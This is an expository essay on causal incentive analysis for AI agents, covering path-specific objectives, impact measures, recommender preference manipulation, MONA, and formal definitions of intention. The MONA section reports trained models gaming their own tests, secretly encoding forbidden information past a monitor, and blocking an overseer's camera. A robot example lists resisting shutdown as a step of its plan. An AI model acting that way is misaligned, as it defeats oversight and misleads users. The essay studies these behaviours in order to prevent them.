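Kasirzadeh and Evans also propose a test for whether a recommender exploits its influence over users. They compare its policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences, and count any difference as exploitation. This test would rightly flag their simulated recommender, but it could also flag one that avoids influencing people. Suppose polarising posts earn 6 clicks but harden opinions, which loses 3 clicks, while neutral posts earn 5. The optimal recommender shows neutral posts and leaves opinions alone. If posts had no effect on opinions, it would show polarising ones, so the test would count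 it as exploiting an influence it never uses.

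## A game that sells weapons: influence that remains when the incentive is removed

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their recommender with one trained as if posts had no effect on opinions. A developer could also deploy that kind of recommender, which would gain nothing from changing anyone's opinions. In 2020, Carey and colleagues had proposed a similar approach that rewards the recommender for the clicks a model predicts from users' original opinions, instead of for their actual clicks. This removes the instrumental control incentive (ICI) on opinions, but the posts can still change them.

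### Counting the clicks that unchanged opinions would bring

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned this proposal into a general method. A *path-specific objective* counts what a decision gains along some causal paths and ignores what it gains along others. The developer chooses a variable *X* to protect, here users' opinions, and a default decision *b*, such as showing neutral posts. To score any decision *d*, the developer then takes three steps:

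1. Work out *X*<sub>*b*</sub>, the opinions users would have after the default decision.
2. Work out how many clicks *d* would bring from users with those opinions.
3. Give the recommender that number as its reward.

The score of *d* is therefore

E[*U*<sub>*d*, *X*<sub>*b*</sub></sub>]

This is a nested counterfactual, like the one in the definition of an ICI, but *X* now has the same value whichever decision the agent makes. No decision can change the reward through *X*, so there is no ICI on *X*.

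We can apply this to the recommender that chooses between neutral posts, which earn 5 clicks, and polarising posts, which harden opinions. The default is to show neutral posts.

| Polarising posts earn | Hardened opinions add | Actual clicks from polarising | Path-specific score of polarising | Best posts by actual clicks | Best posts by path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | Polarising | Neutral |
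| 6 | 3 | 9 | 6 | Polarising | Polarising |
| 6 | −3 | 3 | 6 | Neutral | Polarising |

In the first row, the recommender stops showing polarising posts under the new objective. In the second, the clicks on these posts still make them worth showing, so the recommender hardens as many opinions as before, although it no longer has an ICI on those opinions.

The bottom row is more worrying. It describes the recommender that the test by Kasirzadeh and Evans would wrongly flag. This recommender leaves opinions alone because hardening them loses clicks. A path-specific objective removes this deterrent, because it ignores clicks lost through opinions as well as clicks gained through them. The recommender then starts to harden opinions, and actual clicks fall from 5 to 3.

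The method works best when an agent would otherwise invest in changing someone's opinion. Suppose a site suggests five posts in turn, and a user who doesn't click on a suggestion leaves. Users click on a post about cats 50 percent of the time. They click on a post about pandas only 40 percent of the time, but anyone who does so becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks on every later panda post. The expected numbers of clicks are:

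- five cat posts: 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97
- five panda posts: 0.4 × 5 = 2
- five panda posts, if opinions never changed: 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.66

A recommender that maximizes actual clicks shows pandas. With a path-specific objective, it compares 0.97 with 0.66 and shows cats, so the site gets less than half as many clicks. If the site had only panda posts, the recommender would turn users into panda enthusiasts under either objective.

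The developer also has to decide what "unchanged" means. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating how opinions would develop under a policy the developer trusts. If that is too hard, the developer can assume a rule for how opinions develop by themselves, or freeze them at their current value. With any of these methods, the value must not depend on the agent's actual decision, even indirectly, or the ICI will return.

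### Manipulable and unstable variables

Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for variables they call *delicate*, which are subtle and manipulable. A variable is *subtle* if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it. For example, it may be wrong to rank people's political views, and the law may forbid a trading program from targeting a particular market price. A variable is *manipulable* if deliberate action can easily cause a bad result.

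Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the variable is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They also describe a website that makes users type a phrase before deleting a project, which prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop someone who wants the project gone. A path-specific objective does the opposite, removing the incentive to do damage without preventing accidents.

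In their smaller experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path always gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can get through only by barging the person into a river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. If the designers had thought to deduct 11 for barging, the short path would have given −1. The path-specific agent scores each path as if the person stayed where they were. This makes the short path worth nothing, so the agent takes the long path for a reward of 1, although nobody has told it that barging is bad.

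Farquhar and colleagues then gave the agent a 10 percent chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short path. They regard this as a strength because the agent adapts to changes in a delicate variable without seeking them. Its average reward, counting the penalty for barging, was 0.9, close to the 1 it would get by always going the long way.

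The larger experiment used a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in the kinds of article they saw. Twenty copies of the site each had a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaced the worst networks with copies of the best. This selection favoured networks whose users had become more predictable, so it rewarded changes in preferences even though no network planned ahead. Farquhar and colleagues changed only the score used for selection, calculating it as if preferences had not responded to the recommendations. The score still included changes in users' loyalty to the site, since there is nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good recommendations.

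Over 2,000 steps and 100 runs, users' preferences changed less under all three versions of the path-specific score than under the ordinary score. The networks predicted clicks about as accurately, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Preferences still drifted, as they did even when a program chose articles at random. They drifted faster when the predictions were accurate, because an accurate network repeatedly shows each user the same kind of article.

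So preferences in this simulation are unstable, and good recommendations alone can change them. Stability may be a more reasonable assumption for the code that computes an agent's reward, which an agent is unlikely to rewrite by accident. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may also be fairly stable, because people already face many attempts to influence them, but they acknowledge that stability is hard to prove. The case for using the method on people's opinions depends on this assumption, which fails in their own simulation.

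### A flashy sword and a flashy mace

*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, includes in its list of planned work an objection that Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised in 2021. The objection concerns cases where the protected variable always changes together with another one.

A mobile game chooses each new player's first opponent to maximize how much the player spends on weapons. If a stronger opponent wins with an expensive weapon, the player may credit the weapon for the win and buy one. Influencing how the player ranks the weapons is therefore a way to raise revenue, so there is an ICI on that ranking. To remove the ICI, the developer scores each opponent by what the player would spend if the player kept their original ranking.

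Suppose the game sells a plain longsword for $5 and a flaming sword for $20. They are equally good in a fight, and new players know this. Fighting an opponent with a longsword leaves the player's ranking of the swords unchanged, and the player buys a longsword. Fighting an opponent with a flaming sword makes the player overrate flaming swords and buy one. Either fight teaches the player how to use a sword. With the original ranking, the player would buy the cheaper sword after either fight, so both opponents score $5. Because the scores are tied, the game no longer has an incentive to choose the opponent with the flaming sword, but it has no incentive to avoid that opponent either.

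Now replace the flaming sword with a flaming mace, again for $20 and again no better than the longsword. Players learn to use whichever weapon they see, so those who fight a mace-wielder pick up some skill with a mace and also come to overrate it. Skill and ranking always change together, and the game's records fit two explanations of what players buy:

| Player's skill | Player's ranking | Does this occur? | Spending if the ranking decides | Spending if skill decides |
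|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Original | Yes | $5 | $5 |
| Mace | Overrates the mace | Yes | $20 | $20 |
| Mace | Original | Never | $5 | $20 |

To score the mace-wielding opponent, the game has to predict how much a player with mace skills and the original ranking would spend, but no player has ever had that combination. If the game has learned that the ranking determines spending, it predicts $5, and the new objective works as intended. If it has learned that skill determines spending, it predicts $20 and keeps matching new players with mace-wielders. The records don't favour either explanation.

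Carey and colleagues had already warned about proxies such as anger, which both brings clicks and hardens opinions. In that example, the proxy has a real effect on what the system is rewarded for. In the game, skill can serve as a proxy even if it has no effect on spending, because the system's model represents it as having one.

More data may help if a few players learn to use the mace without overrating it, but these players may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't care how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The game would then choose everyone's opponents based on what the artist did.

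The developer could also protect skill by scoring each opponent as if the player's skill had not changed either. Both opponents would then score $5 again. But this works only if the developer can list everything that changes along with the ranking. Each additional protected variable also leaves the game with fewer legitimate ways to increase spending, and if the developer protected enough of them, they might as well choose opponents at random.

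Everitt and his co-authors conceded that an agent can still influence a variable that has no control incentive, particularly when the variable carries information about utility. In their 2021 paper, they renamed what Carey and colleagues had called a control incentive an *instrumental* control incentive. The new name makes clear that control is a means to something else, "as opposed to control arising as a side effect", as they put it in their progress report. They add there that control can also arise because two variables carry information about each other.

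Armstrong replied that the problem is more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the protected variable. If players stop overrating the mace and start overrating an equally expensive axe, spending on axes rises. The game's model attributes the increase to axe skills, and the game starts matching new players with axe-wielders. The game chooses opponents based on whatever players can be led to overrate, just as it would if it were manipulating their rankings on purpose.

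This objection doesn't refute the definition, since there is no ICI on rankings under the new objective. But the absence of an ICI doesn't imply the absence of manipulation. The new name makes readers less likely to assume that it does, but doesn't help a developer who wants to stop the game from misleading its players.

### Impact incentives

Carey defines a further kind of incentive for influence of this sort, which need not serve the objective. An *impact incentive* on a variable *W* depends on three choices by the analyst:

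- a baseline policy π′, for comparison
- a distance function δ, which measures how far apart two values of *W* are
- a threshold *c*, the largest distance that the analyst is willing to overlook

*W*<sub>π</sub>(ε) is the value of *W* under policy π when the background variables have the values ε. There is an impact incentive on *W* if, for every optimal policy π, there is some ε such that

δ(*W*<sub>π</sub>(ε), *W*<sub>π′</sub>(ε)) > *c*

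In the recommender example, polarising posts earn 6 clicks and neutral ones earn 5. Hardened opinions add no clicks, so there is no ICI on opinions. Suppose polarising posts move each user's opinions by 4 points on a ten-point scale. If the baseline is to show neutral posts and the threshold is 3 points, there is an impact incentive, because the only optimal policy moves opinions by more than that. There is none if the threshold is 5 points, or if the baseline is the company's previous recommender and it polarised users just as much.

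An ICI can also exist without an impact incentive. When polarising posts earn 1 click and hardened opinions add 3, there is an ICI on opinions, as we saw earlier, but the optimal recommender produces the same opinions as the baseline.

Carey proves that a diagram admits an impact incentive on a variable *W* exactly when directed paths run from the decision to *W* and from the decision to a utility node. The path to utility need not pass through *W*, as it must for an ICI. If the decision cannot reach *W*, the distance is always zero. If the decision cannot reach any utility node, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so at least one optimal policy has no impact. If both paths exist, Carey uses the same kind of copying model as in the ICI proof, with a baseline of always choosing 0, to show that the diagram admits the incentive.

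Deleting the arrow from opinions to clicks therefore rules out an ICI but not an impact incentive. In the mace version of the game, a system that believes skill decides what players buy has an impact incentive on rankings but no ICI.

The sword version shows that the definition has the same gap as the ICI. Both opponents score $5, so one optimal policy misleads players and another doesn't. The agent therefore has no impact incentive, although training could produce either policy.

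### Penalising impact makes the variable matter

Since a path-specific objective doesn't prevent side effects, a developer might prefer to penalise them directly. An *impact measure* subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between the variable's actual value and its baseline value:

*U* − λδ(*W*, *W*<sub>π′</sub>)

The number λ sets the penalty for each unit of distance. Suppose the recommender whose polarising posts earn 6 clicks loses half a click for each point that opinions move. Polarising posts move opinions by 4 points, so their score falls to 6 − 2 = 4. Neutral posts still score 5 and become the best choice, so the penalty prevents a side effect that a path-specific objective would have allowed.

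But the penalty gives the recommender an ICI on opinions, which made no difference to its utility before. If it showed neutral posts while users had the opinions that polarising posts would have given them, its score would fall from 5 to 3. Carey points out that this is a general feature of impact measures. When a developer penalises a policy's effect on a variable, the agent has an incentive to keep that variable near its baseline.

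Whether this is harmful depends on the baseline. Suppose the developer uses each user's opinion on the day they joined, and a user then reads a book that moves their opinion by 4 points. The recommender is penalized 2 clicks for a change it did not cause. If it can find posts that would move the user back to their old opinion, and showing them loses only 1 click, it gains by showing them. The penalty has then produced sought influence in a recommender that previously had only incidental influence. This doesn't happen if the baseline is what the user would have thought if shown neutral posts, because the user would have read the book in that case too.

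Carey recommends a path-specific objective when the worry is deliberate manipulation and users should remain free to discover new interests. An impact measure suits cases where the developer knows what value the variable should have and wants the agent to defend it. For example, a company may want its recommender to counteract political activists who post material that draws users towards extremism. Farquhar and colleagues make the same contrast, saying that their agent tries neither to avoid influencing a delicate variable nor to keep it constant.

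### Clicks that nobody can observe

Both approaches can require the developer to know what would happen in a situation that never occurs. A path-specific objective uses the number of clicks that polarising posts would get from users if those posts had not changed their opinions. An impact measure uses the opinions that the same users would have had under another policy.

Carey and colleagues suggest predicting clicks with a model trained on people who have each seen only one post, so that no earlier post has influenced them. This seems sound, but it throws away most of the data a site collects. The site also has to estimate each person's original opinions from very few clicks.

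The difficulty grows when an agent acts repeatedly. Suppose the first post affects how long a user stays on the site. A longer stay brings more clicks, which the objective should count. It also exposes the user to more posts, which change the user's opinions, and the objective should ignore clicks gained through that change. To calculate the score, we need to know how long the user stays under the chosen post to count clicks, and how long the user stays under the default post to work out opinions. No experiment can provide both for the same user in the same session. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem showing that experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect when some variable, like the length of the stay here, lies on both a path that should count and a path that should be ignored. They note that a simulator can still calculate the effect.

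An impact measure can avoid part of this problem. Carey suggests comparing the distribution of opinions under two policies instead of each person's opinion, which a company can do by giving each policy to a different group of users. But this comparison misses some changes. As with the two lectures that each attract half of the class, one policy could harden the opinions of half of the users, and the other policy could harden those of the remaining half. Every user's opinion would then depend on the policy, but the penalty would be zero because the two distributions would be the same.

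Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to infer the missing preferences from behaviour. They assumed that users choose items according to a known, fixed formula, in which a user is more likely to pick an item the more they would enjoy it given their current preferences. With this formula, a record of what each user saw and chose provides evidence about the user's preferences at each moment. A neural network can then learn how preferences change in response to recommendations and predict how they would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed.

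They tested this on 10,000 ten-step records of simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. The network estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules for how preferences changed. It still did fairly well when the assumed formula for how users make choices was wrong.

Carroll and colleagues then trained recommenders with and without a correction for changes in preferences. They built the simulation so that users with certain preferences were more predictable, which gave a recommender an incentive to shift users towards those preferences. The corrected objective added three scores for the items users chose, one each for their preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The table shows results from training with access to the true simulated users.

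| Preferences used to score the chosen items | Ordinary training | Corrected training |
|---|---|---|
| At the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Users of the ordinary recommender were highly engaged, but they ended up with items that had no value by their initial standards. The correction reduced engagement by about 30 percent and greatly improved the other two scores. In a more realistic test, Carroll and colleagues trained both recommenders on the network's predictions alone. The three scores then totaled 15.52 with the correction and 3.36 without it.

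Scoring items by initial preferences resembles a path-specific objective, but the simulated users chose items according to their current preferences. A recommender could therefore still raise its score by influencing those preferences, for instance by keeping them close to where they began. This means the corrected objective leaves an ICI on preferences and works more like an impact measure.

Carey cites the method as one set of natural assumptions under which a developer could estimate how much users would click if their preferences hadn't changed. The assumption about choices is the hardest to defend for real people, because nobody can observe their preferences directly to check it. Carroll and colleagues found that a worse formula also predicted users' choices less well, so poor predictions give a developer some warning that the formula is wrong. But this check couldn't distinguish the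 two explanations in the mace example, because both predict every observed purchase equally well.

### Replacing outcomes with a forecast

A developer can avoid estimating these counterfactuals by asking an overseer to judge each action in advance. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this with a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its total reward over many steps. MONA trains it to maximize only the reward for the current step, plus a bonus from an overseer for actions that seem likely to be useful later. The overseer must not wait to see what happens. Using the graphical criterion for an ICI, they prove that the agent then has no ICI on later states or rewards, whereas ordinary training gives it one on all of them.

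In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the problem well. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that all had the same right answer, so that almost trivial code would pass. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did much better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

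Another experiment gave the model loan applications in which nationality helped to predict repayment, and a monitor checked its notes for mentions of nationality. Ordinary training led the model to secretly encode nationality in the notes. In a simple grid world, an agent given ordinary training learned to block the camera that recorded its work, so that it could score twice for a task it should have done once. MONA prevented both the secret encoding and the camera blocking.

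These are harder tests than the news site, because the agents had real opportunities to cheat over two or more steps, and agents trained in the ordinary way found them. The protection is still limited, because the agent keeps an ICI on the overseer's approval and can gain by misleading the overseer within a single step. The experiments also showed that cheating over several steps can return if the approval depends on outcomes, because an action's later consequences then affect its reward again.

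A recommender with a short horizon can also shift preferences. Carroll and colleagues trained one that considered only the immediate response to each recommendation. It moved simulated users towards the same preferences as the recommender that planned ahead did, though less strongly.

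## An arsonist and an insured aeroplane: formal definitions of intention

Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Ward and colleagues use this story to introduce a test for intention. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to burn the garage, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, he would want to light the fire just as much, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

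We test for an instrumental control incentive (ICI) by keeping the agent's best policy and changing one of its effects. We test for intention by taking a policy the agent rejected and adding an effect of the policy it chose. If this makes the rejected policy at least as good as the chosen one, that effect was the agent's reason for its choice.

Suppose the insurance payment is worth 100 to Bob and the garage is worth 60. Lighting the fire gives him 100 − 60 = 40, and leaving the garage alone gives him 0. The table shows what he would gain or lose if he didn't light the fire but one of its effects happened anyway.

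| Effect that happens anyway | Bob's utility if he lights no fire | At least 40? | Does he intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| The garage burns down, so the insurer pays | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Alice's car burns | 0 | No | No |

Bob would rather keep his garage, but a fire that started by itself would leave him exactly as well off as one he set. So he intends the garage to burn as a means of getting the money.

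### Reasons that are only enough together

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner turned this idea into a formula in 2018. Ward and colleagues restate it for causal influence models. The agent chose policy π and could have chosen an alternative π′. *Y* is a set of variables, and *Y*<sub>π</sub> stands for the values they take under π. The agent intends to influence the variables in *Y* if

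E<sub>π</sub>[*U*] ≤ E<sub>π′</sub>[*U*<sub>*Y*<sub>π</sub></sub>]

and no smaller subset of *Y* satisfies the same inequality. The alternative comes from a *reference set*, which may contain every other policy or only a natural default, such as doing nothing.

The definition uses sets because a person can have several reasons for acting, none of which is enough alone. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives money to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Suppose these benefits are worth 5, 4 and 3 to her, and the donation costs 6. She gains 12 − 6 = 6 by donating. If she could get one of the benefits without donating, she would gain at most 5 by keeping her money, so she would still donate. If she could get any two, she would gain at least 7 by keeping her money, so she would not donate. Each benefit belongs to such a pair,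 so under the definition she intends all three.

The charity also sends Alice a newsletter, which she doesn't care about. A set containing two of the benefits and the newsletter satisfies the inequality, but so do the two benefits alone. The definition requires that no smaller subset satisfy the inequality, so it excludes the newsletter.

### A viewer who falls asleep

The formula identifies which variables an agent intends to influence, but not the values the agent wants them to have. Under the formula, a surgeon and a poisoner both intend to influence whether a patient lives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore added two conditions for intending a particular value. The value must be possible under the agent's policy, and no other possible value may be better for the agent.

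Ward and colleagues show that these conditions can select the wrong value. Their example is a video recommender that some users leave running when they fall asleep. Suppose a tenth of users fall asleep, and the app then records 8 hours of viewing whatever it is showing. The others watch for 1 hour if the programme suits them and not at all if it doesn't. The average viewing times are:

- suitable programmes: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 hours
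- unsuitable programmes: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 hours

The recommender chooses suitable programmes, and it intends to influence viewing time. Under the 2018 definition, it intends users to watch for 8 hours because that is the best possible value, although some will do so whatever it shows. It does not, under this definition, intend anyone to watch for 1 hour, although this is the only result its choice brings about.

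Ward and colleagues correct this by fixing an outcome in some cases and leaving it alone in others. A *setting* is one complete assignment of values to the background variables, which here determine who falls asleep. The analyst chooses a set of variables *Y* and, for each of them, the settings in which to fix it. *W* stands for all these choices of settings. An agent that follows π intentionally causes the outcome of *X* in a setting if *X* is in *Y*, the setting is one of those chosen for *X*, and some policy π′ in the reference set satisfies

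E<sub>π</sub>[*U*] ≤ E<sub>π′</sub>[*U*<sub>*Y*<sub>π</sub>|*W*</sub>]

As before, no smaller choice of variables or settings may satisfy the inequality.

Suppose the recommender showed unsuitable programmes, but the users who stayed awake still watched for 1 hour. The average would be 1.7 hours, the same as for suitable programmes, so there is no need to hold viewing time constant for the users who fall asleep. The recommender therefore intends the 1 hour for users who stay awake, but not the 8 hours for those who fall asleep.

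Ward and colleagues also discuss a robot surgeon whose patient will probably die during an operation but will certainly die without one. The robot intends the patient to survive in the settings where the operation succeeds. It does not intend the patient's death in the other settings, even though death was the more likely result, because the patient would also have died without the operation.

Requiring the settings to be minimal can also give a strange answer, such as that Bob intended the insurance payment in dry weather but not in wet weather. Suppose the weather will be dry with probability 0.7 and wet with probability 0.3, and that if Bob lights the fire, his garage will burn and the insurer will pay in either case. If he lit no fire but still got his 100 in dry weather, he would average 70, which is more than the 40 he gets from arson. Fixing the payment in dry weather is therefore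 enough, while fixing it only in wet weather would give him an average of just 30.

The definition then implies that Bob intends to collect the money if it is dry but not if it is wet. If dry and wet weather were equally likely, fixing the payment in either one would give him 50, and he would intend to collect it in both. Bob's motives are the same under either forecast, so this seems to be a flaw in the definition. It arises because the payment is worth more than Bob's overall gain, so part of it is enough to change his mind.

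### Intending only what you believe you cause

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Halpern's definition of an actual cause refines the everyday test of whether the outcome would have happened without the decision.

The proof relies on minimality. If the outcome in some setting would be the same under the alternative policy, fixing the outcome there would change nothing, so a minimal set would not contain that setting. In every setting that remains, the alternative leads to a different outcome. An agent therefore cannot intend an outcome that it believes it cannot affect, which rules out the 8 hours of viewing by people who are asleep as an intended outcome.

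The theorem concerns the agent's beliefs, and Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a story philosophers have long discussed. Louis plans to kill his uncle. On the drive to his uncle's house, he becomes so nervous that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not cause it intentionally, because in his model of the world the pedestrian was somebody else.

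With this theorem, Ward and colleagues prove only that intending an outcome implies causing it. The converse is false, since Bob causes the loss of Alice's car without intending it, so Carey's description of the theorem as an equivalence is incorrect.

The definition depends on the agent's beliefs, so an observer who cannot inspect the agent's model needs another test. Ward and colleagues define a behavioural one, based on how the agent reacts when somebody fixes the outcome.

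### Adding an effect or taking one away

Carey calls the kind of intention described so far *additive*, because we add an effect to the alternative policy. He also defines a *subtractive* kind, in which we take an effect away from the policy the agent chose. If π is optimal and π′ is worse, there is subtractive intent to influence the variables in a set *Z* when

E<sub>π</sub>[*U*<sub>*Z*<sub>π′</sub></sub>] ≤ E<sub>π′</sub>[*U*]

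and no smaller subset of *Z* satisfies the inequality. In Bob's case, this means that he would do no better by burning his garage than by leaving it alone if the insurer refused to pay. He would have −60 instead of 0, so he intends to get the money in this sense too.

The two kinds can differ when the value of an effect depends on what else the agent does. For example, a recommender might get 7 clicks per user from polarising posts, which harden opinions, and 5 from neutral posts, which don't. The table shows three ways hardened opinions could affect the number of clicks.

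| Hardened opinions add 3 clicks to | Polarising posts, soft opinions | Neutral posts, hardened opinions | Additive intent? | Subtractive intent? | ICI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of post | 4 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Polarising posts only | 4 | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neutral posts only | 7 | 8 | Yes | No | No |

When hardened opinions add clicks only to polarising posts, those posts are worth showing only because they harden opinions. If opinions stayed soft, the recommender would get 4 clicks from polarising posts and more from neutral ones. Yet there is no additive intent, because a recommender that shows neutral posts gains nothing from hardened opinions.

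This is a problem for additive intent, because Ward and colleagues want their definition to cover every necessary step towards an intended result. In their example, a robot must get coffee beans, operate an espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off in order to fetch a coffee. If we compare this plan with doing nothing, the robot doesn't seem to intend to get the beans, since a robot that does nothing has no use for them. The definition gives the right answer if the reference set includes a plan that leaves out only that step. The recommender has no such alternative, because it can choose between only two kinds of post.

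The last row shows the opposite error. Polarising posts get 7 clicks from anyone, but users with hardened opinions click more on neutral posts, perhaps because they want a break from arguing. The recommender gains nothing from hardening opinions, since it doesn't show neutral posts. It still has additive intent, because neutral posts would get 8 clicks if opinions hardened anyway.

Subtractive intent gives the more plausible answer in both rows where the two kinds differ. Carey notes that it is also closer to the ICI, which likewise starts from the optimal policy and changes one of its effects. An ICI requires only that expected utility changes, while subtractive intent requires it to fall at least as low as that of the alternative.

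### The same diagrams but different models

Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as the ICI, and Carey extends the result to subtractive intent. If no directed path runs from the decision through the variable to a utility node, fixing the variable makes no difference to utility, so the variable cannot belong to a minimal set. If there is one, the copying model from the ICI proof also produces an intention.

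Ward and colleagues conclude that their notion of intention corresponds to instrumental goals, which an agent pursues for the sake of something else. The theorem supports a weaker conclusion, that a diagram allows an ICI on a variable if and only if it allows an intention to influence that variable. Once we know the functions, an agent can still have one without the other.

Farquhar and colleagues also connect incentives to intention: they treat an agent's influence on a variable as intentional when the agent has an incentive over that variable. They point out that an advantage of this definition is that nobody needs to know how the agent works. The definition also counts some unwelcome side effects as intentional.

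Suppose an agent can build a factory, which brings in 10 but causes pollution that costs the agent 2. Building is the optimal policy, with a utility of 8 against 0. We can now apply each test to the pollution:

- **ICI:** if the agent built the factory without causing pollution, its utility would be 10 instead of 8. The two numbers differ, so there is an ICI.
- **Additive intent:** if the pollution happened anyway and the agent built nothing, its utility would be −2. This is less than 8, so there is no additive intent.
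- **Subtractive intent:** if the agent built the factory without causing pollution, its utility would be 10. This is more than the 0 it gets by not building, so there is no subtractive intent.

The agent has an incentive to control the pollution and causes it, so Farquhar and colleagues would call it intentional. But the agent would rather avoid the pollution, so both definitions of intent handle this case better than the ICI does.

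In his thesis, Carey describes an ICI as present when changing the variable would lower the agent's performance. This description would exclude the pollution, but his formula, like the original by Everitt and colleagues, also counts changes that would raise performance. Changing the formula to match the description would exclude unwelcome side effects, but not effects that an agent welcomes without needing them.

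The broad use of "intentional" does little harm to the method Farquhar and colleagues propose. By the shared criterion, a path-specific objective rules out both an ICI on the protected variable and an intention to influence it. So they are right that the trained agent does not intend to influence that variable, provided the agent's own model matches the one used in training.

An agent can also intend an effect on which there is no ICI. This can happen when two policies tie for the highest utility. The recommender, for example, can either show something addictive or match each user's taste for comedy or drama, and both policies have a utility of 1. We can add a variable to this example for whether the user is addicted. Addictive content makes users addicted, and users watch if they are addicted or if the content matches their taste.

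If a recommender with the addictive policy failed to addict a user, the user would not watch, and the recommender's utility would fall from 1 to 0. Matching users' tastes is also an optimal policy, and under it users watch whether or not they are addicted. An instrumental control incentive (ICI) has to hold under every optimal policy, so the recommender has no ICI on addiction.

Suppose that a recommender has chosen the addictive policy. If it had always shown comedy instead, only half of its users would have watched. But if the drama fans had been addicted anyway, they would have watched the comedies too, and the recommender would have got its full utility of 1. It therefore intends to addict the drama fans. A comparison with always showing drama shows that it also intends to addict the comedy fans.

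The answer depends on the reference set. Suppose the set contains only the policy of matching tastes. That policy already has a utility of 1, so nothing needs to be fixed, and the definition implies that the recommender intends nothing, not even that people watch. Carey avoids such cases by requiring the alternative to be strictly worse. But a critic would probably still want to know why the recommender addicts its users when it could have given them what they like. The definition cannot explain this, because both policies have the same utility.

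An ICI is a property of a decision problem, while intention is a property of an agent that has chosen a particular policy. A developer who finds no ICI on addiction knows that the objective doesn't require addicting users, but the recommender may still addict them in order to make them watch.

### A bomb on an insured aeroplane

Bob may not intend to destroy Alice's car, but few people would accept this as an excuse. Criminal law covers such cases with oblique intention, which applies to side effects that a person knew were almost certain. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, takes an example from the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales. Somebody places a bomb on an aeroplane to collect the insurance. They do not want to kill the passengers but know that everyone on board will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes.

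In England and Wales, a jury may find that this person had the intention required for murder only if it is sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and that the defendant realised this. The Model Penal Code, which many US states have adopted at least in part, has a similar category for people who cause a result "knowingly". It ranks just below causing it on purpose.

Ashton uses the law to derive twelve requirements for a definition of intention that suits algorithms. Several concern the difference between intending a result and achieving it. An assassin who shoots from so far away that a hit is unlikely still intends to kill. A bomber who unknowingly buys a fake bomb from the police has the same intention as one whose bomb works. Another requirement is that people intend the necessary means to their ends. In 1960, an English court found that a man who bribed a mayor had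 intended to corrupt a public official, even though his aim was to expose corruption.

Ward and colleagues condense the list to seven requirements and argue that their definition meets six of them. The unmet requirement is that near-certain side effects can count as intended, as they can in law. The definition excludes these effects because Ward and colleagues want to capture only results that the agent desires.

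Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applies the earlier formulas to the aeroplane. The bomber owns the plane and would otherwise go shopping. The insurance payment is worth 100, shopping 1, and the passengers' deaths some negative amount. If that amount is −20, planting the bomb has a utility of 80. The table shows the bomber's utility from going shopping if one effect of the bomb happened anyway.

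| Effect that happens anyway | Utility of going shopping | At least 80? |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays | 101 | Yes |
| The plane explodes, so the insurer pays and the passengers die | 81 | Yes |
| The passengers die | −19 | No |

The owner intends the payment and the explosion, but not the deaths. Ashton points out that the first row is problematic because the insurer would never pay for a plane that had not exploded. The formula requires a utility for this impossible situation, and it is unclear what that utility should be.

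Whether the deaths count as intended also depends on the wording of the minimality condition. In Ashton's restatement of the 2018 definition, we compare only sets that include the variable we are asking about. The deaths and the payment together would make shopping as good as the bomb, but the deaths alone would not, so the deaths count as intended. In the version by Ward and colleagues, we also consider the payment alone, which is enough to make shopping as good, so the deaths do not count as intended. This matches the result that Ashton reports.

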